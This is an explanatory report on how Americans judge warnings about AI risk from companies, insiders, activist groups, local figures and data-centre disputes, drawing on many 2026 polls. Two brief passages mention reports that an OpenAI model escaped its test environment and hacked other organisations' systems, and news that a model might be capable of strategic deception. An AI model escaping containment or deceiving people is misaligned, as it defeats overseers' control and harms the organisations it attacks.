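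Politicians divide people far more than scientists do. During Donald Trump's first term, Calice and colleagues found that 68% of Republicans and 27% of Democrats at least somewhat trusted the White House to keep society's interests in mind as AI developed. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports a February and March 2026 survey that asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better than Trump on eight issues. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have, and that 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight. The question invites partisan answers by naming two rivals, but a warning about AI from either of them would invite a similarly partisan response.

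## How are AI companies and activist groups heard when they warn of danger?

Few Americans think AI companies are open about the risks of their products, yet about half believe the industry's leaders are sincere when they warn that AI could kill everyone. Much less is known about how people hear activist groups, because pollsters have rarely asked about them. Companies and activist groups both have a stake in being believed, since companies have products and shares to sell and activist groups need members, donations and attention. Listeners have to judge how much of a warning reflects the danger and how much reflects the speaker's interests.

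### The companies' reputation

In Morning Consult's May 2026 poll of 1,048 American adults, only 12% agreed that the leaders of US AI companies are "generally credible and trustworthy", the lowest agreement for any of the 16 favourable statements that Laughlin lists. Only 13% agreed that the companies are upfront about the limitations and potential risks of their products, and 13% agreed that they sincerely want to limit the harm.

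Only 31% of respondents agreed with the most popular compliment, that the companies make information easier to access. Twenty-eight percent agreed that untrustworthy people run the companies, so at least 60% neither vouched for the leaders nor called them untrustworthy. A third agreed that the companies dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns about AI's risks. People who believe this might still think a warning about extinction is exaggerated, if they suspect that the companies talk about a distant danger to avoid talking about fake videos or personal data.

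In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27% of adults had some or a lot of trust in businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but still above 2023 and 2024. Among adults under 30, that share fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Gallup asked about businesses in general, so some respondents were probably thinking of their bank or employer rather than an AI company such as OpenAI.

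AI companies do even worse when the question is who should make decisions about AI, as the 15% in the Public Record showed. *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* (Johnson, 2026) reports that most voters don't trust the companies' leaders to decide in society's best interests.

Much of this distrust predates the warnings that made headlines in 2026. In Edelman (2024), 35% of Americans trusted AI companies "to do what is right", down from 50% in 2019, while the average across 22 countries fell from 61% to 53%.

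Opinions of particular AI companies are much less settled than opinions of the industry. In March and April 2026, Laughlin reports, 73% of American adults had no opinion on whether to trust Anthropic, and 44% had none on OpenAI. More people trusted each company than distrusted it, by 17% to 9% for Anthropic and 32% to 23% for OpenAI. In a January 2026 poll for the Tech Oversight Project (2026), a critic of the big technology companies, 26% had a favourable opinion of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, 30% had an unfavourable one and 44% had none, while 49% had an unfavourable opinion of Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. When a company head like Altman warns of disaster, many listeners have little basis for judging the speaker except that he or she runs an AI company.

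### Why people might believe a seller's warning

People expect a seller to praise the product. When a seller says something that could put buyers off, self-interest no longer explains the statement, so the seller is more likely to be honest. Admissions get extra weight for the same reason, both in court and in everyday conversation.

The argument depends on whether the warning hurts the company. Suppose the bus driver thinks an honest company head would warn the public 80% of the time, and one who cared only about sales would do so 10% of the time. A warning is then eight times as likely from the honest one, so hearing it should improve the driver's opinion of the speaker a good deal. But the driver might decide that talk of enormous power attracts investors, and that a head who cared only about sales would therefore also warn 80% of the time. The warning would then be no evidence of honesty.

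Both interpretations reached a very large audience in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent four months at Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on keeping AI under human control, publicly backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Hubinger's post came weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people treated the post as either a terrible blunder or calculated fear marketing. Those who called it a blunder implied that it went against the company's interest.

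A few days later, from 13 to 15 September, the firm Public First questioned 2,064 American adults online for a Politico poll, which The Express Tribune reported. About half said that AI leaders who warn the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it. 26% said the warnings are marketing, meant to make the leaders' products seem more powerful or important. The remaining quarter or so apparently chose neither.

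Half accepted that the leaders were sincere, twice as many as called the warnings marketing. That is surprising given how few people call the industry's leaders credible, but people can distrust company heads in general and still believe them on this point. Those who accept the leaders' sincerity may also still think the warnings are wrong.

Actions that cost a company money seem to persuade people more readily than its statements do. Slingshot Strategies' *FOCUS POLL* collected Americans' opinions on AI in their own words. Anthropic had refused to cooperate with the US government on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the government had blacklisted it. Respondents from both parties praised the refusal, including a 27-year-old Democrat who thought Anthropic "should get a medal", and some treated the blacklisting as proof that the company had been right.

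This loosely supports the idea that accepting a loss makes a messenger more credible. Many respondents already opposed the use of AI in warfare and for spying on Americans, so they may have praised the company because it agreed with them. Siegrist and colleagues' work on shared values would predict the same praise even if Anthropic had lost nothing by refusing. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to test whether the refusal also increased trust among people who disagreed with Anthropic's position.

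### Believing the warning and blaming the company

Sincere warnings don't necessarily help a company's reputation, because if its leaders really believe that their product might kill everyone, many people will want to know why they are building it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes how almost every version of the companies' message arouses suspicion. People who hear that today's AI will transform their lives wonder, given their own experience, whether the claim is exaggerated. If they are told instead that future AI could be vastly more powerful, they ask why the companies are racing to build it.

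Axios compares AI companies' warnings to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, and that nobody at Boeing knows how to make it safe. Passengers would probably believe this, and they would get off the plane and demand that somebody close the factory. But inside an AI company, colleagues can use and understand "10%" as shorthand for great uncertainty about something unprecedented.

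Some people who work on AI safety also find the companies' position odd. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a survey of 17 prominent experts in the field. One of them, Daniel Filan, said that if people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, you might think something was going wrong. Another, Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI, said that outsiders struggle to know how far to trust people's stated motives when acting on them keeps leading to the same results as seeking power would.

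AI companies can defend their warnings by saying that they see things the public can't. Axios notes that they work with unreleased models weeks before anyone else and have early data on future models months ahead. If someone's chatbot seems harmless to them but the company head is alarmed, the company head may have seen a better chatbot, though nobody outside the company can check that.

### Is it marketing?

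People who call AI companies' warnings marketing usually suspect one of two motives. A company might want customers and investors to conclude that anything so dangerous must be extremely powerful, or it might want regulation that is too expensive for smaller rivals to comply with.

If AI companies are using fear to improve their image with the general public, it doesn't seem to be working. The branding columnist Rob Walker thinks they are trying to "out-warn each other" when they would do better to help people see the technology's benefits. According to Axios, the companies were in a panic in September because they feared that the public disliked AI and despised data centres, and that both parties would rush to slow or stop AI before the November elections.

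Company heads' forecasts about work seem to have had a similar effect. In an article on a Harris poll, Axios (2026) blames executives' predictions of job losses for some of Americans' apprehension. The poll is only limited evidence for this, because people could fear for their jobs without having heard any executive. Axios also blames data centres, energy costs and the misuse of AI.

The warnings could still be marketing to investors, who may be attracted by the power that alarms everyone else. A message can lose a company public goodwill and still raise its share price. Hubinger's post invited this suspicion because it came before a share sale that, Axios reported, could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. But Axios also notes that influential people had given similar estimates for years. One of them, the Nobel-winning AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, has put the chance that AI causes human extinction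 at between 10% and 20%. This long record makes the warnings harder to explain as a stunt for one share sale, though it doesn't prove that they are right.

Politicians on both sides have accused the companies of seeking favourable rules. The Politico question doesn't measure how many people agree, because the only motive it offered besides sincerity was making AI products look powerful or important. Quinnipiac University found in September that 86% of Americans support independent safety standards for AI companies, so a company that asks for rules is asking for something popular. But people who want an independent body to set the standards could well be suspicious of a company that offers to help write them.

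A warning could also bring the company regulation it doesn't want, so any company that warned in the hope of gentle rules was taking a considerable risk. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) raised the possibility of unwanted regulation in March, along with the simpler possibility that the company heads are being honest. By September, even Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who had been among the loudest advocates of beating China to advanced AI, was calling the risks "dangerous and frightening" and asking for guardrails.

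It is hard to tell how much the insiders' warnings changed opinion. Posts about Coxon's resignation drew well over 100 million views on X, but seeing a post doesn't mean believing it, and one person can account for many views. YouGov described concern about AI as rising quickly in its poll of 18 to 21 September. By then, people had also heard that an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked into other organisations' systems, which would have worried them whether or not they believed Hubinger.

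### Who counts as an activist?

Almost nobody has measured trust in AI activists directly. The closest figures come from surveys about non-governmental organisations (NGOs) in general. In November 2023, Edelman asked people in 26 countries whom they trusted to tell them the truth about new technologies. On average, 54% trusted NGO representatives, compared with 74% for both scientists and "someone like me", 66% for technical experts at companies, 51% for chief executives and 47% for journalists.

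People seem to trust technical knowledge more than commitment to a good cause, even when the person with the knowledge works for the company. NGO representatives were hardly more trusted than chief executives. But these results are averages across 26 countries and vary widely between them, and people asked about an NGO may think of the Red Cross rather than a group that wants to halt AI.

In Edelman's October 2025 poll on generative AI, the heads of non-profits also ranked below scientists in all five countries. They led chief executives by 11 points in the United States but trailed them slightly in Brazil. Because the countries and the wording changed, we can't conclude that trust in NGOs has fallen since 2023.

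The groups that warn about AI also differ a great deal from one another, though Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* notes that their activism might all look the same from the outside. The table lists four of the organisations described in the guide.

| Organisation | What it does |
| --- | --- |
| Stop AI | Uses civil disobedience, such as blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices |
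| PauseAI | Holds small, lawful protests for a temporary pause in training the most powerful general AI systems |
| ControlAI | Runs advertising campaigns and lobbies politicians, and doesn't organise demonstrations |
| Center for AI Safety | Organised a 2023 statement on AI risk that Sam Altman backed |

PauseAI and Stop AI used to be closer. According to PauseAI, Stop AI's founders set up their own organisation in 2024 because PauseAI's leaders wouldn't let them break the law. Stop AI has since become hostile to much of the AI safety field. One of its protesters went on stage at a conference to insult a speaker who chairs a trust connected to Anthropic, and another shouted during an event with Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who also warns about AI.

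Even specialists can blur the differences. When Transformer, a newsletter about AI politics, described the groups as "anti-AI", commenters speaking for PauseAI objected that the organization opposes a particular kind of very capable AI and that most of its members consider themselves optimists about technology. The newsletter amended its article. A viewer who sees ten seconds of a protest on the news is even less likely to understand what the groups oppose.

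Trusting a street campaigner mostly means accepting that a danger is urgent. Trusting a researcher at a non-profit means accepting a finding, and trusting a watchdog means accepting its judgement about whether a company has behaved well. Bryson Gillette's respondents put researchers near the top for guidance on AI safety, and the 86% support for independent standards suggests that people like the idea of a watchdog. Neither result applies to street campaigners. The support for standards may not extend to a particular watchdog either, since people might approve of independent standards in principle but reject whoever sets them.

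Most people may have no opinion of any of these groups. Akshyae Singh, who trains people to make online videos about AI safety, told Transformer that outside Washington and Silicon Valley the public's response is mostly "Who are you guys?" A protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, and some of their signs would have puzzled anyone who didn't follow the subject. If few people know PauseAI, a low trust figure for it would be hard to interpret, because a poll that forced people to answer would mostly measure their reaction to the name.

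### Do disruptive protests help the moderates?

When one group blocks an entrance, it could help or hurt groups that ask for similar things politely. Stop AI might make PauseAI seem reasonable by comparison, or it might convince the public that everyone who worries about AI is an extremist. Sociologists call both outcomes radical flank effects, and they could happen at once among different people.

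No poll or experiment seems to test this for AI groups, but there is evidence of what the moderates fear. In November 2025, OpenAI reportedly locked down its offices after threats from someone linked to Stop AI. Stop AI announced that a senior member had allegedly renounced non-violence and assaulted a colleague who stopped him from trying to buy weapons. It denounced him and said it had alerted the authorities and the AI companies. According to Transformer, PauseAI's American branch quickly stated that it doesn't work with Stop AI and never has, although it had once held a joint protest with that member.

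The Center for AI Safety was just as quick to protect its name. In 2025 it hired John Sherman, a podcast host and former television producer, to communicate with the public. A little over two weeks later it parted ways with him, after clips surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the companies' labs. Sherman regretted the language and explained that he meant the public would reasonably want to shut the work down. The center evidently thought one employee's rhetoric could damage its influence, which depends on looking sober. It may have been right, but its main audience is politicians and researchers, who pay much closer attention than the public does.

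The moderates also disagree about whether to seek a mass following. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, thinks the field's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation. He fears that a clumsy popular movement could ruin both, and that a campaign that took up everybody's concerns would end up dropping the issue of extinction. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replies that Congress will act on AI anyway and that whoever has organised supporters will shape the result. McCoy thinks protests about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres will draw crowds, but rich technologists talking about extinction won't.

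Leicht's argument assumes that the public sees these groups as credible experts, and the evidence for that is thin. People trust scientists, but few could connect a particular safety organisation with science. McCoy's argument fits better with what people report worrying about, and Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) likewise recommends starting with present problems and raising AI as a threat in itself later. But protesting against a data centre doesn't mean that people trust anyone's warnings about extinction. Transformer, which mostly sides with McCoy, also has ties to the field, because its main funder is also one of the main funders of AI safety work.

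An experiment could settle part of the question about disruption. Researchers could show half of a panel a news report about a blockade and the other half an unrelated story, then ask everyone for their views on PauseAI, on a research non-profit, and on a pause in AI development. They would need to ask about the organisations and the policy separately, since people can turn against protesters and still agree with their demands.

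### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, which he had allegedly tried to set on fire. A federal complaint alleges that he meant to kill Altman (Fortune, 2026). He was carrying a document that named other AI executives, and he is believed to have written a blog predicting that AI would cause human extinction. Gunfire hit the house two days later, but the two people police arrested for it reportedly had no connection to him.

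Many social media comments about the attack were gleeful. Transformer quotes an Instagram user who asked where to contribute to the bail fund and a Reddit user who joked about the skill it takes to pour a good cocktail. Some of the people cheering had their full names on their profiles. The newsletter compares this to many young people's admiration for Luigi Mangione after the killing of the head of a health insurance company in 2024. It concludes that people outside the AI world celebrated the attack, while those inside condemned it.

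That contrast is too simple, because people who are horrified by a firebombing seldom post jokes about it, so comment sections overrepresent those who aren't. No pollster seems to have asked Americans about this attack, but a poll about a different target gives some idea of how opinion might divide. When vandals were attacking Tesla cars and dealerships, RMG Research asked whether the attacks were justified. According to The Daily Signal, 70% said no, 19% said yes and 11% weren't sure. Support for firebombing a family's home would probably be lower, but even a few per cent of American adults would be millions of people, more than enough to fill the comments under a news story.

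AI safety groups condemned the attack at once. PauseAI rejected "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". It also had to explain that the suspect had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted 34 messages there. None explicitly called for violence, although one had been flagged as "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026). Agustín Covarrubias of Kairos, a non-profit that encourages people to work on AI risk, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the attacks were horrifying. He thought that it was wrong to blame the AI safety community, but that it was time to consider how to stop debates about AI safety from inspiring extremists.

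Some people blamed the companies instead. Users of X pointed out that AI executives had often suggested that the technology could cause disaster or mass unemployment. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, a column whose writer is engaged to an Anthropic employee, asked who had made the rhetoric so heated. Altman asked everyone to tone it down, but also wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified". Few company heads would concede so much to their critics just after someone had tried to burn down their house. People tend to believe statements that go against the speaker's interest, so the concession should have made Altman more believable, but nobody measured whether it did.

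Transformer argues that warnings of extinction don't reliably drive people to violence, because decades of warnings about climate change have not led to the attacks on oil executives one might expect. If they did, both the companies and the activists would have reason to stop giving them. Transformer suggests that political organising gives angry people something better to do. The climate comparison is only partly reassuring, since climate campaigners rarely say that everyone could die within ten years. Threats against AI companies were still rising in July, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (2026).

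The attack doesn't seem to have turned the public against slowing AI down. In the Politico poll five months later, 48% of Americans thought AI was already good enough and wanted to pause its development to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted development to continue. PauseAI has demanded a pause since 2023, but the poll didn't mention the group, and many of the 48% had probably never heard of it.

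## Do local figures and neighbours carry more weight?

Hardly anyone has met an AI campaigner or the head of an AI company, but most people know their neighbours, a doctor and perhaps a local councillor. Americans trust the people closest to them on AI more than they trust most organisations, though they don't extend that trust to local government. There is little evidence that neighbours' opinions change what people believe about AI's dangers.

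### Trusting the neighbour but not the council

In the Morning Consult poll that Laughlin reports, net trust to use AI responsibly was slightly positive for family (plus 7) and friends (plus 5). It was minus 14 for AI companies, minus 22 for state and local government, and minus 28 for the federal government. Being local may therefore help a government a little, but not enough to put it ahead of the companies.

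Respondents rated state and local government together, so some may have been thinking of a distant state capital. Others may have doubted their council's competence with AI but not its honesty. State governments look better when people are asked whom they trust to make decisions about AI. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) describes another Morning Consult poll, from late May, in which 41% of adults had a lot of or some trust in state governments to make these decisions, compared with 36% for Congress, 47% for the general public and 54% for independent scientists.

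People can trust their friends on AI without adopting their views. *Navigating the AI landscape*, from Queensland University of Technology (QUT), summarises a study of what makes people in Australia, Spain and the United States support responsible AI in local government. The views of friends, family and coworkers made no significant difference. The strongest factor was how risky people thought AI was, and people who knew about their government's AI policies were also more supportive. QUT concludes that on complex and unfamiliar technologies, people rely more on their own understanding and experience than on what others think.

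That conclusion is too strong. If a neighbour's shrug makes AI seem less dangerous to the bus driver, that influence would show up in the driver's own rating of the risk, and the driver might not remember the conversation. The study also measured support for AI in local government, which few people have discussed with friends, rather than beliefs about whether AI might cause a disaster.

### Three communities and a technology they hardly used

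*Making good* (O'Keeffe, 2025) describes the closest look at how place affects people's views of AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, worked with 47 people in Belfast, Southampton and Brixton, a district of south London. Six "community researchers", two in each place, who were active in local schools, churches, charities or campaigns, helped to design the study, recruit participants and interpret the results. They recruited through local charities' networks in Belfast, in cafés and libraries in Brixton, and through community events and social media in Southampton.

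The team wanted people whom AI research usually misses, and 94 put their names forward. A third of participants said they had experienced poverty, 26% said they had a disability, and 19% said they had faced exclusion because of their citizenship status. The team found it hard to recruit men from poorer backgrounds. Many participants volunteered, campaigned or worked for charities, so they may have had more faith in community action and more experience of arguing with officials than their neighbours did.

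Each group met in person twice, in late November and mid-December 2024. Participants first discussed what makes a society good and later considered where AI fitted in. Between the two meetings, all three groups joined the same three online lessons about AI.

O'Keeffe describes the participants as "not quite living with AI". They used a shared board to post examples of AI they had come across, and 64% of the posts were about consumer technology, such as Spotify, Alexa or a tool someone had bought for work. Otherwise, AI played only a small part in their lives. A student had noticed classmates using it and wasn't sure whether to join in. Others talked about customer service staff whose customers mistook them for chatbots. Most participants expected AI to spread through public services and workplaces soon, and thought the change would be large and unavoidable.

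Participants couldn't judge how AI had worked in their local hospital or police force, so they judged the hospital and the police instead. A group in Belfast decided that the police should not use facial recognition cameras in public places for now, although in a national survey 91% of people in the United Kingdom and 88% of those in Northern Ireland saw benefits in the technology. The group worried about misuse and discrimination, but its main reasons were distrust of the bodies that oversee the police and unresolved grievances from Northern Ireland's past. One participant objected that calling for another oversight body was a relic of the old sectarian politics.

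The survey and the workshop findings are compatible, because someone can see the benefits of facial recognition and still not want this police force to have it. Pollsters who ask only about benefits would miss that objection. A similar objection came up when participants in Belfast imagined software to help local people apply for jobs. A man with long experience of trade unions and local government said that in the real world AI would mean "brown envelopes", or bribes.

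Brixton's residents face long waits for mental health care, and its group decided unanimously that AI should not diagnose mental illness. It also decided that AI should not make art, which participants saw as helping to hold a multicultural area together. Southampton's group included musicians and other artists who already used AI in their work, and they were much more relaxed about its use in art. The group welcomed AI for ordering supplies and planning menus in a care home, provided that staff spent the time saved with residents.

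Some participants whose local doctors or emergency call handlers had let them down were more enthusiastic about AI, because they had lost confidence in the human alternative. By contrast, a young asylum seeker in Belfast was frightened that the Home Office, the ministry deciding his case, might use AI to make such decisions.

We can't be sure how much of this is due to place. With about 16 people in each group, a few more freelancers in Southampton or charity workers in Belfast could have changed the discussion. The groups also worked through different exercises, so we don't know what the Brixton group would have decided about the care home. O'Keeffe doesn't consider place the strongest influence on people's views, and also points to age, cultural background and personal experience. The study is most convincing where participants explained their reasoning in terms of local history, as they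 did about policing in Belfast.

### What the participants learned from each other

Some people joined the project hoping that others in their community, or an authority they trusted, could answer their questions about AI. One participant was tired of conspiracy theories and of "the diversity of personal opinion I get from my friends at my local" (the pub). National polls show that many people trust their friends to tell the truth about AI, but this participant's friends, though honest, disagreed and had no way to settle the matter.

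Fellow participants changed at least one person's mind. This person arrived cynical and "probably quite fearful", but came to see a lot of potential in AI after talking to people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Each group included at least two people with ADHD or learning difficulties, and some of them said AI had let them write in minutes an email that used to take all day. They spoke from experience, which made them honest and well informed on that point. Their accounts are evidence that AI is useful, but a listener could learn little from them about whether it is dangerous.

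Some participants in the groups associated fear with ignorance, and O'Keeffe reports that this occasionally kept other participants' concerns from being heard. If the same thing happens among friends, worried people may learn to keep quiet, and everyone else will conclude that nobody they know is worried.

Many participants mentioned news stories that a new OpenAI model might be capable of strategic deception. Yet none of the expectations the institute drew up from the workshops concerns people losing control of AI. One Southampton participant did fear for the human species, because of the fossil fuels and water that AI consumes. The lessons may have influenced the expectations, because they taught that AI doesn't think like a human, makes mistakes and reflects its makers' biases, which directs attention to unfairness and corporate power. The study therefore doesn't show that people in these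 places are unworried about catastrophe.

### Roadshows and cafés

Local events usually have hosts with their own aims. In May and June 2024, Manchester City Council and Manchester Metropolitan University held five free roadshows in community spaces in the north of the city. According to the Local Government Association's *Manchester City Council*, over 40 residents came to the hour-long sessions, and three university researchers led them. The researchers explained what AI is and where people already meet it, then discussed questions such as whether to trust automated decisions in social care, whether a robot pet is a good idea, and whether residents would let an elderly relative use a self-driving wheelchair.

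The organisers reached people whom online surveys tend to miss. *Greater Manchester People’s Panel for AI continues to inspire and grow* (Kaleem, 2024) reports that 56% of the 41 residents involved were women, 24% were 65 or older, 31% were Asian or Asian British and 11% were Black. Their survey answers showed average increases of 31% in understanding of AI, 34% in knowing that people can challenge automated decisions, 35% in knowing how AI is used in everyday life and 40% in trust in AI systems.

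These percentages are hard to interpret without the original scores. On a five-point scale, for example, a rise from 2.5 to 3.5 is a 40% increase, but 3.5 still indicates only moderate trust. Neither account mentions a comparison group or a later survey. People who have just spent an enjoyable hour with friendly researchers may also give the answers they think the researchers want.

Manchester Metropolitan University says its wider project, which began with roadshows in Salford and Stockport in 2022, aims to increase people's trust in AI and undo the bad impression it thinks the media have given them. The council, which paid for the work, is exploring AI for its own services. These interests don't make the lessons inaccurate, and the residents also learned how to challenge the council's decisions. But a host who set out to warn people might well have reported a fall in trust after an equally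 informative hour. The council considers trusted community spaces essential to the roadshows' success, but the results don't show whether the same session would have worked less well in a university lecture hall.

Professors at Auburn University in Alabama host "AI cafés", where local people talk about what they want from AI. The university's *AI for good* reports that at a café in November 2025, people worried about privacy, creativity, critical thinking, bias and plagiarism, but also hoped for a better quality of life and help with complex problems. The account gives no attendance figure or survey results, so it can't show whether the event changed anyone's opinion.

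Xaq Frohlich, a historian of technology who helps to organise the cafés, says he wants to show how framing AI as good or bad shapes public opinion, rather than make that judgement himself. He also wants to offer an alternative to a conversation that rich companies have dominated. He thinks people have always overestimated how much new technologies would change the world, as when they believed radio would end war. His fellow organiser Cheryl Seals, a computer scientist, recalls that people made it through 1999 despite predictions that the world would end that year.

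The bus driver's neighbour made the same argument. It sounds more authoritative coming from a professor, but it is no better as evidence, because we can learn little about one technology from a false alarm about another. Neither the Manchester nor the Auburn organisers set out to discuss extinction, and both events probably leave people calmer. In Kasperson and colleagues' terms, these events are stations that attenuate the signal, whether or not they should.

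### Doctors, teachers, employers and clergy

Edelman's list of messengers left out doctors, teachers, clergy and mayors. Other polls provide some clues, but they mostly ask about something else.

| Local figure | Nearest evidence from American polls | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors | 63% trust doctors more than AI, 16% trust AI more; healthcare providers score −1 for using AI responsibly | Whether patients believe what doctors say about AI |
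| Teachers | Schools and universities score −3 for using AI responsibly | Whether people think of teachers, professors or administrators |
| Employers | "Your employer" scores −6 for using AI responsibly | Whether staff believe their employer's warnings or reassurances |
| Clergy | 7% would accept AI replacing them | Whether worshippers want their views on AI |
| Mayors | State and local government scores −22 for using AI responsibly | How a particular mayor would do |

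In the Washington AI Network poll that compared doctors with AI, close friends and family did almost exactly as well as doctors, beating AI by 61% to 16%. Doctors are the most promising local messengers, since they combine a personal relationship with recognised expertise. But their expertise is in medicine, so a patient has more reason to ask a doctor whether to trust a chatbot's diagnosis than whether future AI might escape human control.

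In Edelman's poll, half of American employees trusted their own chief executive. This makes employers the only group here for which there is also direct evidence on whether people think they are honest. But employers have an obvious interest of their own when the subject is whether AI will take their employees' jobs.

The figure for clergy comes from a question about which professions people would be willing to let AI replace. Washington AI Network concludes that Americans protect jobs that depend on relationships. Yet even fewer people would let AI replace plumbers and electricians (5%), and neither figure shows that people look to these professions for guidance on AI.

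*Making good* comes closer to the question of religion. Faith was central to many participants' idea of a good society, especially for some of the Muslim participants, but the groups didn't develop the subject when they turned to AI. O'Keeffe considers this a limitation of letting participants choose the topics. The subject needed more structure and care, particularly in Belfast, where some people saw organised religion as a source of harm because of the city's sectarian history. She thinks faith leaders could help people understand AI and offer moral leadership on it, but the study didn't test this.

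Edelman's respondents trusted their own chief executive far more than chief executives in general. The same could be true of politicians, so people might still listen to a mayor they know even though state and local government scored poorly.

### When AI arrives next door

Arguments about AI risk are usually about something nobody can see, but people who live near a data centre, a building full of the computers that run AI and other online services, can hear it and read their own electricity bills. *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (2026) counts 603 restrictions on data centres that local governments in 445 counties adopted between January 2017 and October 2026, including 534 in 2026.

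Polls disagree about how unpopular data centres are. Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026) reported in April that about 40% of Americans would support one in their area and 32% would oppose it. Route Fifty's *Water, electricity remain major data center concerns, survey says* (2026) reported in May that Gallup found seven in ten opposed to one locally. Opinion has become more hostile. Kennedy's *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative* (2026) reports that views worsened between January and September in Pew's surveys, and Annenberg also found rising opposition. But many people told Pew that they were unsure, and CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026) reports that few claim to know a lot about data centres. The wording of a question can easily sway people who know so little about the subject.

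In the Washington AI Network poll, published in June, support for a local data centre depended heavily on the terms of the offer. At first, 47% of adults opposed one and 34% supported one. Morning Consult then described a package of benefits: subsidised internet, lower electricity bills, 500 local jobs, money for schools, and guarantees about renewable energy and water. Support rose to 50% and opposition fell to 24%. The share who took neither side grew from 19% to 26%, so some opponents had become undecided. No single benefit was enough to outweigh the opposition.

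The poll's sponsor, which describes itself as a bipartisan forum, released the poll on the day of its annual gala. The gala's sponsors included Anthropic, Amazon, the chip maker NVIDIA and the power company Constellation Energy, which all have reasons to want more data centres. In its press release, the poll's sponsor calls residents' concerns "real – but they are movable". The package partly consists of promises not to cause the harms people fear, such as higher bills and water shortages, and a sponsor with less at stake might have pointed this out.

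Respondents also had to assume that somebody would keep those promises, which residents at real meetings often doubt. American Sentiment's *America on Data Centers* collects 10,202 public comments from 906 local government meetings in 2026, and many speakers said they didn't believe the benefits would arrive. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), which reviews the small amount of existing research, similarly finds that residents may accept that data centres are necessary but doubt that they bring many jobs. The 50% is therefore best read as support for a deal that residents trust, and in a real dispute they may not trust it.

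People who speak at meetings aren't typical either. At 73% of the meetings that American Sentiment covered, nobody spoke in favour of a data centre, although about a third of the public supports having one nearby. A council that listened only to speakers would think almost all its residents were opposed.

### Is the quarrel about AI?

Researchers disagree about whether opposition to data centres is really opposition to AI. Redmond Channel Partner's *Survey finds AI skepticism is fueling opposition* (2026) describes a survey of 6,872 registered voters by the advisory firm Milltown Partners, in which views of data centres were closely tied to views of AI. Tom's Hardware's *Polls reveal local utility hikes and noise drive US data center protests* reports that people's beliefs about AI had little effect. At the meetings, four in five speakers never mentioned AI, and water was their most common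 concern. The poll that Axios reported supports the second view. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* says that the most important factor in that poll was whether people thought a data centre would make their community a better or worse place to live, as it would be for any large industrial project.

The comments at meetings may understate people's feelings about AI. A resident who wants to stop a project has good reason to talk about noise and water, which a council can regulate, rather than human extinction. The link that Milltown Partners found could also come from a general dislike of big technology companies, which speakers at the meetings named 4.3 times as often as AI companies. Someone can oppose a data centre because of Amazon or the water supply without having an opinion on whether AI is dangerous.

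### Whom residents believe about a data centre

Data-centre disputes do provide direct evidence about local messengers. Route Fifty reports a poll by the firm Zencity in which only one in five residents trusted their local officials to give accurate information about a proposed data centre's impact. The question concerns officials' honesty and competence on a matter they deal with themselves, so the result reflects worse on councils than the minus 22 for using AI.

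Escalent, a market research firm, asked Americans which sources of information about data centres were credible. Environmental and community organisations and independent energy experts tied for first, with 30% each. Local electricity companies got 24%, while data-centre companies and federal agencies got 15% each. Escalent also found that appeals to the country's lead in AI did little to make people accept a data centre near them.

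The tie is a good result for community organisations, because the heads of non-profits came well behind scientists in Edelman's national poll on generative AI. One explanation is that people who live near the site would suffer the noise, which gives them a reason to find out the facts and makes it easy for others to share their values. But fewer than a third of respondents rated even the joint leaders credible. The results also depend on how the question is worded. T&D World's *Utilities Can Help Close the Public Knowledge Gap on Data Centers* reports that, in the same research, 46% trust electricity companies to offer factual information, nearly twice the share that rated them credible.

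Residents may also learn from people in the next county. *Data Center Constructions in the United States* reports that some councils have adopted restrictions with no project on the way, so they can't have been acting on their own experience. The paper proposes that restrictions spread between nearby counties where the same opposition group operates, because the group passes on what residents and officials learned in earlier disputes. This would be a two-step flow between towns, with people who have already fought a data centre as the opinion leaders. But neighbouring counties also share local news and attract the same developers, so a cluster of restrictions wouldn't prove that they spread through the group.

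## What do mixed messages do to people's beliefs?

Mixed messages are conflicting claims about AI that reach the same person, whether from one messenger or several. The bus driver got mildly mixed messages from a company head on the news and a neighbour who shrugged. Experiments on health advice show that conflicting claims can confuse people and turn them against experts. There is much less evidence on AI, and most of the AI experiments gave each person only one side of the argument.

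### Experts, companies and politicians

In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. On 31 May, a group of researchers replied in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). They accepted that recent advances might be making it more likely that a future AI goes rogue and wipes out humanity, but they thought other risks from AI were as important and much more urgent. Someone who saw only the headlines could easily have concluded that the second group denied the danger of extinction.

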